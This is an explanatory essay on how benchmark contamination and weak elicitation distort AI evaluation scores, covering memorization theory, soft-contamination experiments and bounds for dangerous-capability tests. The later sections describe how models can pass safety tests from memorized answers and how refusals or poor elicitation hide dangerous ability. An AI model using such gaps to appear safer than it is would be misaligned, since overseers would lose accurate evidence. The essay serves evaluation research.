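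Most of that drop probably has nothing to do with memorization. Requiring several correct answers in a row lowers any score that isn't already 100%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also chose only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that some variants change the objects or the layout, not just the wording. The exam still helps interpret the MMLU result, because it shows that accuracy can vary between versions of a question even when no answers have leaked. It also matters to a buyer whose software runs the same task every day with nobody checking, since a model that is right on most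 days may not be good enough.

### Why good learners memorize rare cases

There is a theoretical argument that memorization is part of learning well. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, tried to explain why the most accurate image and text classifiers fit almost every example in their training data, including odd and mislabelled ones. He defined memorization by comparing a model trained on the whole dataset with one trained on the same dataset without example *i*:

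memorization of *i* = P(correct on *i*, trained with *i*) − P(correct on *i*, trained without *i*)

If the difference is large, the model gets the example right only because the example was in its training data. This is very close to what "memorized" means for a benchmark answer.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many types, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. A few types are common, and a long tail of others are rare. In a training set of *n* examples, many of the rare types will appear exactly once. If the learner can't work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it must either memorize the label or get it wrong. Getting it wrong barely affects accuracy if the type is so rare that it will hardly ever come up again. But if the type accounts for about one case in *n*, it may well come up again, and in a long-tailed distribution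 such types together make up a substantial share of future cases. The learner can't tell from a single example how rare its type is, so to be as accurate as possible it has to memorize all of them.

The theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of lone examples the model gets wrong)

τ is the average frequency of a type that appeared exactly once. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only examples of their type, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. A learner that ignored all of them would lose about 17% × 0.47, or 8 percentage points of accuracy. With ten possible labels, guessing would recover a tenth of that, leaving the loss of about 7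 points that Feldman reports. Even the best possible learner gets about 15% of new cases wrong, because their types never appeared in training and it can only guess their labels.

A model that relies on memory may still have learned well, which answers one objection to a contaminated score. If users' requests have a long tail of rare cases, a model that did not memorize rare examples would serve those users worse. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help a model with cases that combine them.

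But the theorem does not show that the score is right. In Feldman's model of realistic data, memorizing an example helps because it improves accuracy on other cases of the same type. Getting the same example right again adds almost nothing, but a contaminated test gives credit for it. Feldman also measures accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data, whereas benchmark makers choose items for their own reasons. If they invent a puzzle unlike anything users ask, a leaked answer raises the score without making the model better at users' tasks. So the buyer still needs to know *r*.

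The theorem is also about classification, and it assumes that all cases of a type share one label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the research that followed, calls it unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. Writing a report or repairing a program differs even more from the theorem's setting.

### Which kinds of use have a high recurrence share

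Records of what people ask for give some idea of where *r* is high. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of consumer conversations up to July 2025 in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Nearly 80% were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. In OpenAI's summary of the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages are "asking", 40% are "doing" (the user wants the model to produce something) and 11% are "expressing".

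The share of real tasks that repeat training data is probably highest for factual questions about settled matters and for explanations of standard subjects. Many web pages cover these, and such requests resemble the tasks on which Aerni and colleagues found the most overlap. The share should be lower for practical guidance, much of which depends on the person. For example, many web pages give training plans for a first marathon, but probably none gives one for a nurse who works night shifts and has a bad knee.

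For much of the writing, *r* must be close to zero. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask the model to change text they supply, according to the HBS AI Institute's summary of the study. The training data can't contain the corrected version of an email someone wrote this morning, even if it contains many requests to make an email more polite. The same holds for questions about a firm's contracts or meeting minutes, unless those documents were in the training data.

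Some programming tasks repeat what is in the training data and others don't. Standard functions and questions about public software libraries recur often, as Allamanis's duplicate files would suggest. According to *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025), a store of earlier answers could serve 55% of new requests for code generation and 45% for documentation of programming interfaces, but 12% for conversation, 10% for legal questions and 6% for medical ones. These figures depend on how similar two requests must be for the system to reuse an answer. They again compare requests with each other, so the low medical figure doesn't mean that medical answers are rare in training data.

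By contrast, when a programmer has to fix a fault in a private codebase, the model may remember how the public libraries work, but it has never seen the fix. Aerni and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that code models rarely reproduce training data in natural use. A longer task may also be only partly familiar. If nine steps of a repair are routine and the tenth is specific to the firm, recall helps with the nine, but the repair fails if the model gets the tenth wrong. *r* describes such work poorly because it treats each task as either seen or unseen.

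Business use probably has a lower *r* than consumer use. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. Those tasks usually involve the employer's own material. But business use is the least well documented. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The buyer at the software firm would find little about similar firms in any of these records.

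Researchers could measure *r* directly for a model with public training data. The search that found equivalents of benchmark problems in Olmo 3's training text would work just as well on a sample of real chat requests, though people would need to judge whether each passage found answers the request. Buyers of a commercial model can't do this, but they can take a few hundred of their own recent tasks and check how many had a published answer before the model's training ended. The result would be a rough estimate, because a published answer may not be in the training data, and the model may not have retained it if it is.

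## Why memorized answers cannot show the ability to solve new problems

The researcher in the coding example compared a score of 80% with last year's 65% and concluded that models had become better at solving programming problems. Memorized answers can't support that conclusion, because it is about the ability to solve new problems, and a model that repeats a stored answer hasn't solved one. Recall can still help a buyer, since some of the firm's tasks may have published answers.

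### How new a problem has to be

A problem can differ slightly or greatly from those a model has practised on. The smallest difference is a new item of a known type, such as another equation of the form ax + b = c with different numbers. A new type of item in a familiar domain differs more, such as a puzzle about people's ages for a model that has practised only on written-out equations. A problem in a new domain differs most, as when a model trained on mathematics has to find out why a pump keeps failing.

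François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes three degrees of generalization that roughly match these steps. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task after seeing many examples, as when a program sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization means handling a wide range of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly other animals.

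He also asks whether a situation is new only to the system or also to its developers. Developers who have read a test can prepare a model for similar items, even if they keep the test's own items out of the training data. A good score then shows that the model can handle new items of a type its developers knew about, which is less than the researcher may want to claim.

A model can also memorize methods, not just answers. *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* reproduces a July 2024 post in which Chollet compares two ways of solving 3x + 5 = 2. Someone can recall a memorized method for ax + b = c, or work out a method knowing only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide. He regards the first as retrieval, just like memorizing the answers to a list of equations, and only the second as adapting to something new. Someone replying to the post doubts that these are different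 kinds of thinking, and suggests that a bright pupil and a mediocre one may differ only in the way a later model differs from an earlier one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had made a similar objection a month earlier in an interview with Chollet, *Francois Chollet* (2024). He argued that nobody would say a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorized algebra. Patel is right if the researcher is claiming that models can do school algebra, because that claim is about using a stored method. But a stored method is not enough to show that models can find methods for kinds of problem they have never met.

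### Buying skill with training data

Chollet's main argument is that skill at a task comes from prior knowledge, experience and the ability to generalize. Developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by adding prior knowledge or training data, without improving its ability to generalize.

He illustrates this with a lookup table for a video game that stores many game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, the table finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. Its ability to generalize depends entirely on its rule for judging similarity, which never changes. But if its makers can generate unlimited gameplay, they can add entries until the table plays as well as they want.

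OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It had also learned only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill is better evidence of general ability in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and could probably learn other things the same way. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine, because its makers may have supplied the skill by other means. Leaked test answers are an easy way to do that.

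Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The researcher needs only the point that two models can reach 80% with very different mixtures of training data and generalization, and that the score doesn't show which mixture produced it. But Chollet thinks task performance is the right measure when people only want the system to do the task exactly as specified.

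### How much a correct answer proves

The same point follows from a basic rule about evidence, which philosophers of statistics call the law of likelihood. A correct answer supports the claim that a model has an ability only if the answer is more likely with the ability than without it. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(correct with the ability) / P(correct without it)

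Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can solve a type of programming problem. A model with the ability would get such a problem right 90% of the time, and a model without it would get it right 20% of the time, by luck or by a partial method. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 4.5, which raises the researcher's estimate from 50% to 82%. If the answer has leaked, and a model without the ability would get it right 85% of the time from memory, a correct answer multiplies the odds by only about 1.06 and raises the estimate to 51%.

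This slightly understates the evidence from the leaked item, because a model with the ability could also use its memory. If recall works equally often for both kinds of model, the capable one succeeds about 98% of the time. Belief that the model has the ability then rises to 54%, so a correct answer is still very little evidence.

A longer test may not help much if the problems have leaked. If the model gets 90 out of 100 unseen problems right, the researcher can be practically certain that it has the ability. If all 100 have leaked, and the model could answer 85% of them from memory alone, the same score raises the researcher's belief that it has the ability from 50% to about 75%. If it could answer 90% from memory alone, that belief stays at 50%, and no number of further leaked problems will change it. To interpret the score, the researcher would therefore have to know, to within a few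 percentage points, how well the model could do from memory.

The MATH experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues comes close to the extreme case, since nearly all the correct answers came from memory. A researcher who knew that the training data contained that many copies of the test would learn almost nothing about mathematical ability from even a perfect score.

### What models learn from reworded test items

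A model may also do well without the wider ability even if the exact test items never appeared in its training data. The most detailed evidence for this comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, who searched Olmo 3's training data for equivalents of test items and then measured how such equivalents affect scores. They count a training item as an equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so an equivalent can use different words or pose a more general problem.

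They searched 260 gigabytes of text, containing a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from the later stages. For each test item, a program picked out the passages closest in meaning, and an AI model judged which of them were equivalent to the item. Every problem in the MBPP programming test had at least one equivalent, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems (77.5% according to an appendix). Common filters would have caught few of these passages. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

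Spiesberger and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some equivalents. But the estimates could also be too high, because the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs in a check against 190 human-labelled pairs. With 100 passages to judge for each problem, even a 1.4% error rate would flag about 76% of the problems that had no equivalent, if the errors were independent. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many of these errors, but the CodeForces figure is still less reliable than it looks. The MBPP figure is more reliable, because about 40% of the close matches sampled for that test were equivalents.

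Training data can contain solutions equivalent to a benchmark's even if the benchmark itself never leaked. MBPP consists of basic exercises, such as writing a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain functions that do this. The score is no less valid as a measure of basic programming, but it can't show that a model can solve kinds of problems that were not in its training data.

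To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They used versions of half the items in a test, with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Then they tested Olmo 3 on the original items from both halves and on a related test:

| Test and fine-tuning data | Half used in fine-tuning | Other half | Related test |
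|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, three kinds of reworked story | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic, shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
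| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworked solutions in Python | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries, each written from a tree of facts and deductions. The researchers reworked them by generating a new story from the same tree or by changing some of its less important branches. Since accuracy rose about equally on both halves, recall of particular answers can't explain the gain. The model had become better at MuSR mysteries in general, but not at TrueDetective, the separate set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. The model could solve new items of a known type, but its improvement apparently didn't carry over to a different type.

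This finding is tentative because the related tests were poor. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, and the related test for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions. Some of the MuSR gain may also have come from imitating how Claude works through a mystery rather than from the mysteries themselves.

The other two tests don't fit the pattern well. After training on reworked MBPP solutions, the model's accuracy rose by almost 12 points on HumanEval, the related test, which was more than it rose on MBPP itself. Exact copies produced no such rise. Varied versions of a problem may teach a model something more general than copies do, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. On ZebraLogic, the reworked puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy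 by more than 8 points on both halves. The researchers suspect that these puzzles and their worked solutions had become too different from the originals. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, so many of the items in the "other half" were not new to it.

Training on text that was only similar in meaning to the test items left MuSR and MBPP scores almost unchanged and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a similar topic is not enough to produce the gains. The comparison is not very informative for MuSR, because even the closest passages in the training data were not much like a MuSR mystery.

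A further experiment used a dose meant to be realistic. The MBPP search suggested that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are equivalents of any given test item. The researchers therefore made four reworked versions of each of 125 MuSR items and put these 500 examples into a training set of 10,000. After ten passes through the data, they compared three models with versions trained on clean data:

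| Model | Gain on the 125 items | Gain on the other 125 items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Part of Olmo's gain on the other items came from a drop in the clean version's score, from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. After five passes, the two versions did not measurably differ. The Qwen results are steadier, though Qwen3-8B also improved a little on TrueDetective. The dose is realistic only for tests that resemble MBPP, since the search found no equivalents of MuSR items. At this dose, murder mysteries also made up 5% of the training examples.

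These results matter to the researcher even if nobody leaked the test. A model without any wider ability may do well on new items if its training data contained many items of the same type. Success on items held back from the model therefore doesn't prove that it can reason, though testers often treat it as proof. In the example, the 20% chance of success without the ability may really be 85%. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second test from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance.

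Olmo 3's development shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rising score reflects progress. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% and then to 32.9% over three stages of training. The researchers found no equivalents of the puzzles in the second stage's data, and attribute the first rise to better reasoning. The third stage's data contained many exact copies of the puzzles, so they think the last 4.5 points probably came from training on the test. Someone who saw only the first and last scores could have credited the whole 15-point rise to better reasoning. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

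### Could developers train on everything?

Spiesberger and colleagues cite several sources for the objection that developers can train models on all common tasks, so generalizing to new ones hardly matters. These sources include Chollet's July 2024 post and a 2025 interview with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Chollet and Sutton both discuss the idea, but neither accepts it.

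Patel asked Chollet why anyone should insist that models handle unfamiliar tasks. He argued that models get to see everything, so a task that would be new to a person may not be new to them, and that if everything is in the training data, they can do whatever people can do. Later in the interview, he imagined a company recording the screens of all remote workers and training a model on the skills they use. Such a model might do all their jobs while still, in Chollet's terms, only memorizing.

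In reply, Chollet conceded that memorization can automate almost anything as long as the tasks stay the same, and that this could be worth a lot of money. But he argued that nobody can train a model in advance on everything it will encounter, because the world keeps changing. If the world did not change, he argued, evolution would have given humans a fixed set of behaviours instead of the ability to learn.

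In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton says the world is too large for a model to be taught everything beforehand and never have to learn on the job. He gives the example of new employees, who become useful by learning what their particular clients and colleagues want, and he thinks no training set can contain all of that. Sutton now has a commercial interest in this view. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has co-founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

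These arguments show that training can never cover everything, but not how much it leaves out. In 2024 Chollet thought it left out a great deal, and said an employer would probably notice on the first day if a programmer was really a language model. Models now do much professional programming, so either less of the work is new than he believed or models handle new work better than he believed. Scores on contaminated programming tests can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict high scores.

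Spiesberger and colleagues first reply that developers who stop separating training data from test data should say so. This matters more to the researcher than to the buyer. Without that separation, a score measures how well the training data covers the test. A researcher could use such a score to claim that models can do more tasks than last year, but would need other evidence to claim that models have become better at solving unfamiliar problems.

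One of Chollet's examples illustrates their second reply, that interpolating between known cases may not be as good as handling unfamiliar ones. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In 2024, he said, language models could decode shifts of three or five, which are common on the web, but failed at nine. This is no longer true of the best models. But a model that had learned the rule and one that had stored a few cases would both have got full marks on a test containing only the common shifts. A user would have discovered the difference only when trying a less common shift.

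### Losing the evidence for a claim is not disproving it

If the researcher learns that the coding test had leaked, the 80% score no longer supports the claim that models have become better at solving programming problems, though the claim may still be true. In the worked example, the researcher's confidence in the claim falls back from 82% to about 51%, where it would have been without a usable test. Lowering it well below 50% would require a result that is more likely if the models lack the ability, such as the MATH models' failure on reworded problems. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that readers could easily mistake their paper for a debunking of language models, and say that benchmark gains are confounded, not illusory.

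Evidence that a model can solve new problems can come from problems that nobody has solved. In his interview with Patel, Chollet said he would change his mind about language models if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. Patel, who was defending the models, said it made sense that they wouldn't come up with new theorems as the smartest humans can.

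Two years later, in 2026, AI models solved open problems in mathematics. One result disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

In these cases the model had no published answer to recall, so it was very unlikely to succeed without the ability. A solution can be strong evidence of the ability even if capable models rarely succeed. Suppose a capable model would solve 5% of such problems and an incapable one 0.1%. A single solution then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 50, which raises the probability from 50% to 98%. Solving a leaked school exercise can't do that, even though a capable model would almost always get it right, because an incapable model could recall the answer.

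The number of attempts matters too, because people hear about the successes and not the failures. If an incapable model has a 0.1% chance of solving each problem and tries 1,000, it should solve about one by luck, while a capable model with a 5% chance should solve about 50. One solution in 1,000 attempts would suggest luck, so a developer who announces a solved problem should also say how many the model tried.

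A model cannot solve an open problem by recalling the answer, but it can still recall methods. It may combine techniques from thousands of published proofs, and Chollet said that mathematicians also rely on the shapes of proofs they have seen. This is still novel generalization, because the answer and its close equivalents were absent from training. The size of the step depends on how much the new proof differs from known ones, which takes an expert to judge. Someone may also have already solved a supposedly open problem in a little-read paper, so a claim of novelty requires a literature search.

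The proofs show that some models can solve new problems in mathematics, which makes it more plausible that similar models can do so in programming. But the leaked coding test is still no better as evidence, because the proofs don't show how much of the rise from 65% to 80% came from that ability, or whether the model that scored 80% has it.

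## How the direction of the error affects a claim

The researcher uses a high score as evidence that a model can do something, but that score may come from memory. The official in the coding example uses a low score as evidence that a model can't do something dangerous. Leaked answers usually raise scores, so a model that fails a test even after seeing some of the answers would presumably have done no better without them. The official's claim can therefore hold despite contamination that invalidates the researcher's.

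A lower-bound claim is a claim that a model is at least this capable, and an upper-bound claim is a claim that it is at most this capable. If *I* is the inflation in points, then:

score without contamination = score − I, where I ≥ 0

The score without contamination can't be higher than the published score, so contamination doesn't invalidate an upper-bound claim. A lower-bound claim requires a limit on the size of *I*.

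### An example with a cut-off

Suppose a rule classifies a model as dangerous if it can score 60 or more on a test, and leaked answers add between 0 and 12 points. A model that scores 75 would have scored at least 63 without them, so it is over the cut-off. A model that scores 66 would have scored between 54 and 66, so it could be on either side. A model that scores 52 would have scored at most 52, so it is below the cut-off. This last conclusion doesn't depend on the 12-point limit, because the model would be below 60 however many points the leaked answers added.

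Twelve points is a plausible limit but not a safe one. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a training set that included three copies of six benchmarks. The model scored 10.8 points higher on average than a version fine-tuned only on clean examples. The gain was zero on one mathematics competition and 18 points on another. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that inflation also depends on how far the benchmark score could still rise.

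### When weak testing hides ability

A capable model can get a low score because the testers gave it a poor prompt, no tools or too little computing time. Researchers call the work of getting a model to show what it can do "elicitation". If weak elicitation hides *H* points, then:

score the model could reach = score − I + H

Suppose that *H* is somewhere between 0 and 15:

| Score | Range with inflation only | Range with hidden ability as well |
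|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63 to 75, at least 60 | 63 to 90, at least 60 |
| 66 | 54 to 66, undecided | 54 to 81, undecided |
| 52 | 40 to 52, below 60 | 40 to 67, undecided |

The official can no longer rule out the danger with a score of 52 and now needs a score below 45. The score of 75 still supports "at least 60", because hidden ability could only make the model better. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers can justify the safety of advanced AI systems, similarly treats an argument from inability as conservative only if the developer shows a large margin of safety. The margin is needed because later tools may make the model more capable.

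Fifteen points is a modest figure for *H*. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. Computing time alone can make a large difference. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models use 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as is usual in published tests. The UK AI Security Institute's post on this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tests by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget.

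A score that has levelled off is some evidence that *H* is small, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on time or turns can produce a false plateau. Elicitation can also produce a higher score than some users would get. In one of their set-ups, the software told the model whether each submission was correct and allowed up to 999 submissions. A user whose task has no automatic check shouldn't expect such good results.

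Readers of a published score often can't judge any of this. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) found that only 13% of the documents it examined reported an elicitation budget. That figure is rough because the outside coders who checked the method often disagreed, mostly about which questions applied to which documents.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can't establish upper bounds on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a model has shown everything it can do. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one evaluation and 71% when other researchers gave it better supporting software. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, where testers only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could, because abilities that no attacker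 could bring out don't affect this risk. But Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current tests don't meet even this standard.

They are more confident about lower bounds, and write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the ability. That is too strong if the answer has leaked, since the model may only have recalled it. Contamination therefore undermines the lower-bound claim, just as weak elicitation undermines the upper-bound claim, and a test can easily suffer from both.

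### Who pays for a mistake

The ranges in the table show the worst cases, but an official deciding about the model that scored 52 might prefer a probability. If all values of *I* and *H* within their ranges were equally likely, and the two were unrelated, the chance that the model could reach 60 would be about 14%. Restricting the model would then minimize expected harm if missing a dangerous model were more than about six times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Nobody has shown that the errors are spread so evenly, so the 14% is only an illustration.

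The costs of inflation fall on different people, depending on the claim:

| Claim | What people take a high score to mean | How inflation misleads them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do the work | It looks more useful than it is | Buyers, and rival developers with cleaner scores |
| Safety | The model behaves well | It looks safer than it is | Users and the public |
| Dangerous capability | The model could help someone do serious harm | It looks more dangerous than it is | The developer and legitimate users, through needless restrictions |

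A safety claim is a claim that a model behaves at least as well as some standard, so a model that has memorized how to answer a safety test can pass when it should fail. On a test of dangerous capability, such as knowledge of biological weapons, an inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the side of caution. A score that is too low on such a test puts the public at risk if it hides a real danger.

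Safeguards can make a score too low, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it knows the answers. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want developers to publish results from before and after they add safeguards. The researchers think a model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them may be safe to offer as a restricted online service. They would not release the model itself, because users could then remove the safeguards.

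### A mathematical model of tests for danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat a set of dangerous-capability tests as a lower-bound estimator. They place every test on a single scale of danger, *y*. The estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which the model passes a test, and its true level is *yₜ*. The tests have a sensitivity, *r(y)*, which is the rate at which they detect ability at each level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *x* is then:

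P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to yₜ

For the estimate to stop at *x*, the tests have to miss everything between *x* and the true level. The more sensitive the tests are over that stretch, the less likely this is. If the sensitivity has a constant value *k*, the average shortfall approaches 1/*k* as models become more dangerous. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but by their own formula, which subtracts the truth from the estimate, it is negative.)

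In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the danger threshold is 5. They compare tests with a sensitivity of 2 to tests with a sensitivity of 0.5, and assume that models become more dangerous by one level per time step. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing of the threshold after half a step on average. The less sensitive tests take about one and a half steps, and in just under 10% of cases they still haven't detected it when models reach level 10. If the less sensitive tests drop to a sensitivity of 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, they miss the crossing 40% of the time.

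All this assumes that a model never passes a test above its true level. Bova and colleagues make this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, but acknowledge that such false positives are plausible in practice. Leaked answers can cause them, and an estimate based on the highest pass is very sensitive to them. Suppose there are 20 tests above the model's true level, and it has a 5% chance of passing each one from memory. It would pass only one of them on average, which would hardly change its mean score. But the chance that it passes at least one, and so looks more dangerous than it is, is 64%. Before acting on the highest pass, testers should therefore check whether the model also passes a new task of the same difficulty.

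Bova and colleagues leave the matching upper-bound estimator to future work, but expect it to need only a minor change to their method. Such an estimator might take the lowest level at which the model fails. Leaked answers could only raise that estimate, so it would still be a valid upper bound. But the estimator would also have to assume that the model never fails a test within its ability, which is hard to satisfy because one bad prompt could cause such a failure.

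They also mention that developers facing a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives. Contamination makes this easier, because a developer can attribute a warning to leaked answers even when the danger is real.

### Is the direction known?

The official's argument assumes that errors push the score up, but faults in the test itself often push it down. While working on their MATH experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a widely used program for scoring mathematical answers. Because of the bug, the benchmark's own reference solutions scored only about 70%, and a model that had memorized all of them would have scored about the same. Some items in SWE-bench Verified were faulty too. If an answer key is wrong, a capable model loses a point that a model with the key memorized would gain.

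Exposure itself can lower a score. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to 279 hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. One original problem asked for all the integers that satisfy an equation. The altered version changed the equation and asked only for the smallest, but in 5 of 20 attempts OpenAI's o1-mini listed them all. The study also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This corrected many errors by the larger models but caused many new ones, so most models improved by less than 5 points. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would mislead models in the same way, but did not test this.

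The official's argument may therefore not hold if the training data contained near copies of test questions with different answers. ZebraLogic scores dropped after training on heavily altered puzzles, which suggests that a model that fails after seeing such copies might have passed without them.

Some exposure to test data makes little difference to scores. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) inserted translation tests into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When they included both the original sentences and the translations, scores rose by up to 30 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. When they included only the originals or only the translations, the effects were small and inconsistent. So someone who finds test questions in the training data, without answers, can't assume that the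 score is inflated.

The size of the inflation can also change during training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained small models on five copies of two tests, then on other text until the advantage had almost disappeared. After further training on clean practice problems, the advantage returned, at about 2 to 4 points in most cases. Measuring *I* before that last stage would have given a value near zero.

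Subtracting an estimate of the inflation doesn't necessarily help, because the estimate may have the wrong sign. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compared scores on original and paraphrased items. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals because paraphrasing had made the items harder, so the researchers subtracted the gap for a clean model. But for models that had trained on the paraphrases, the corrected estimate was about −9 points, so subtracting it would have raised scores that were already too high. A comparison with newly written items did detect this contamination.

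Inflation and hidden ability are not always separate. Testers can choose how much randomness a model uses when it picks each word. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised this setting from zero to a commonly used value, the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies of MATH fell by a factor of 40, to the level of uncontaminated models. A tester who adjusts the setting to get a model's best performance may therefore change both inflation and hidden ability.

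An auditor who knows only that leaked answers raise a score and that faulty grading and weak elicitation lower it can't tell whether the score is too high or too low, and has no reason to expect the errors to cancel. The ranges in the cut-off example were useful only because each error had an assumed limit.

### Trends and forecasts

Even if the direction is certain, an error of unknown size can make a comparison over time unreliable. If last year's 65% and this year's 80% are each inflated by 0 to 12 points, neither score is too low, but the real rise could be anywhere from 3 to 27 points. Forecasts are even less certain. A straight line through the published scores reaches 95% in one year, but the corrected line takes nine years if only this year's score is inflated by the full 12 points, and less than seven months if only last year's is.

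The error would cancel if inflation were the same in both years. *Contamination Inflates Scores* gives some support for assuming similar inflation, at least across models from about 2024. Estimated contamination was at most 3.5 points for 95% of model-benchmark pairs, although it reached 16 for one model on GSM8K. In a simulation, differences of about 16 points were needed to change the rankings noticeably. A trend is more easily distorted than a ranking, since 3.5 points is nearly a quarter of the researcher's 15-point rise. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), which uses a different method, finds that sensitivity to contamination differs substantially between models.

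Hidden ability also distorts trends, and the amount hidden can grow as models improve. AISI measures progress by the length of the cybersecurity tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14 for the best current models. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The small budget had therefore understated the rate of progress, while contamination overstates it if newer models have seen more of the test.

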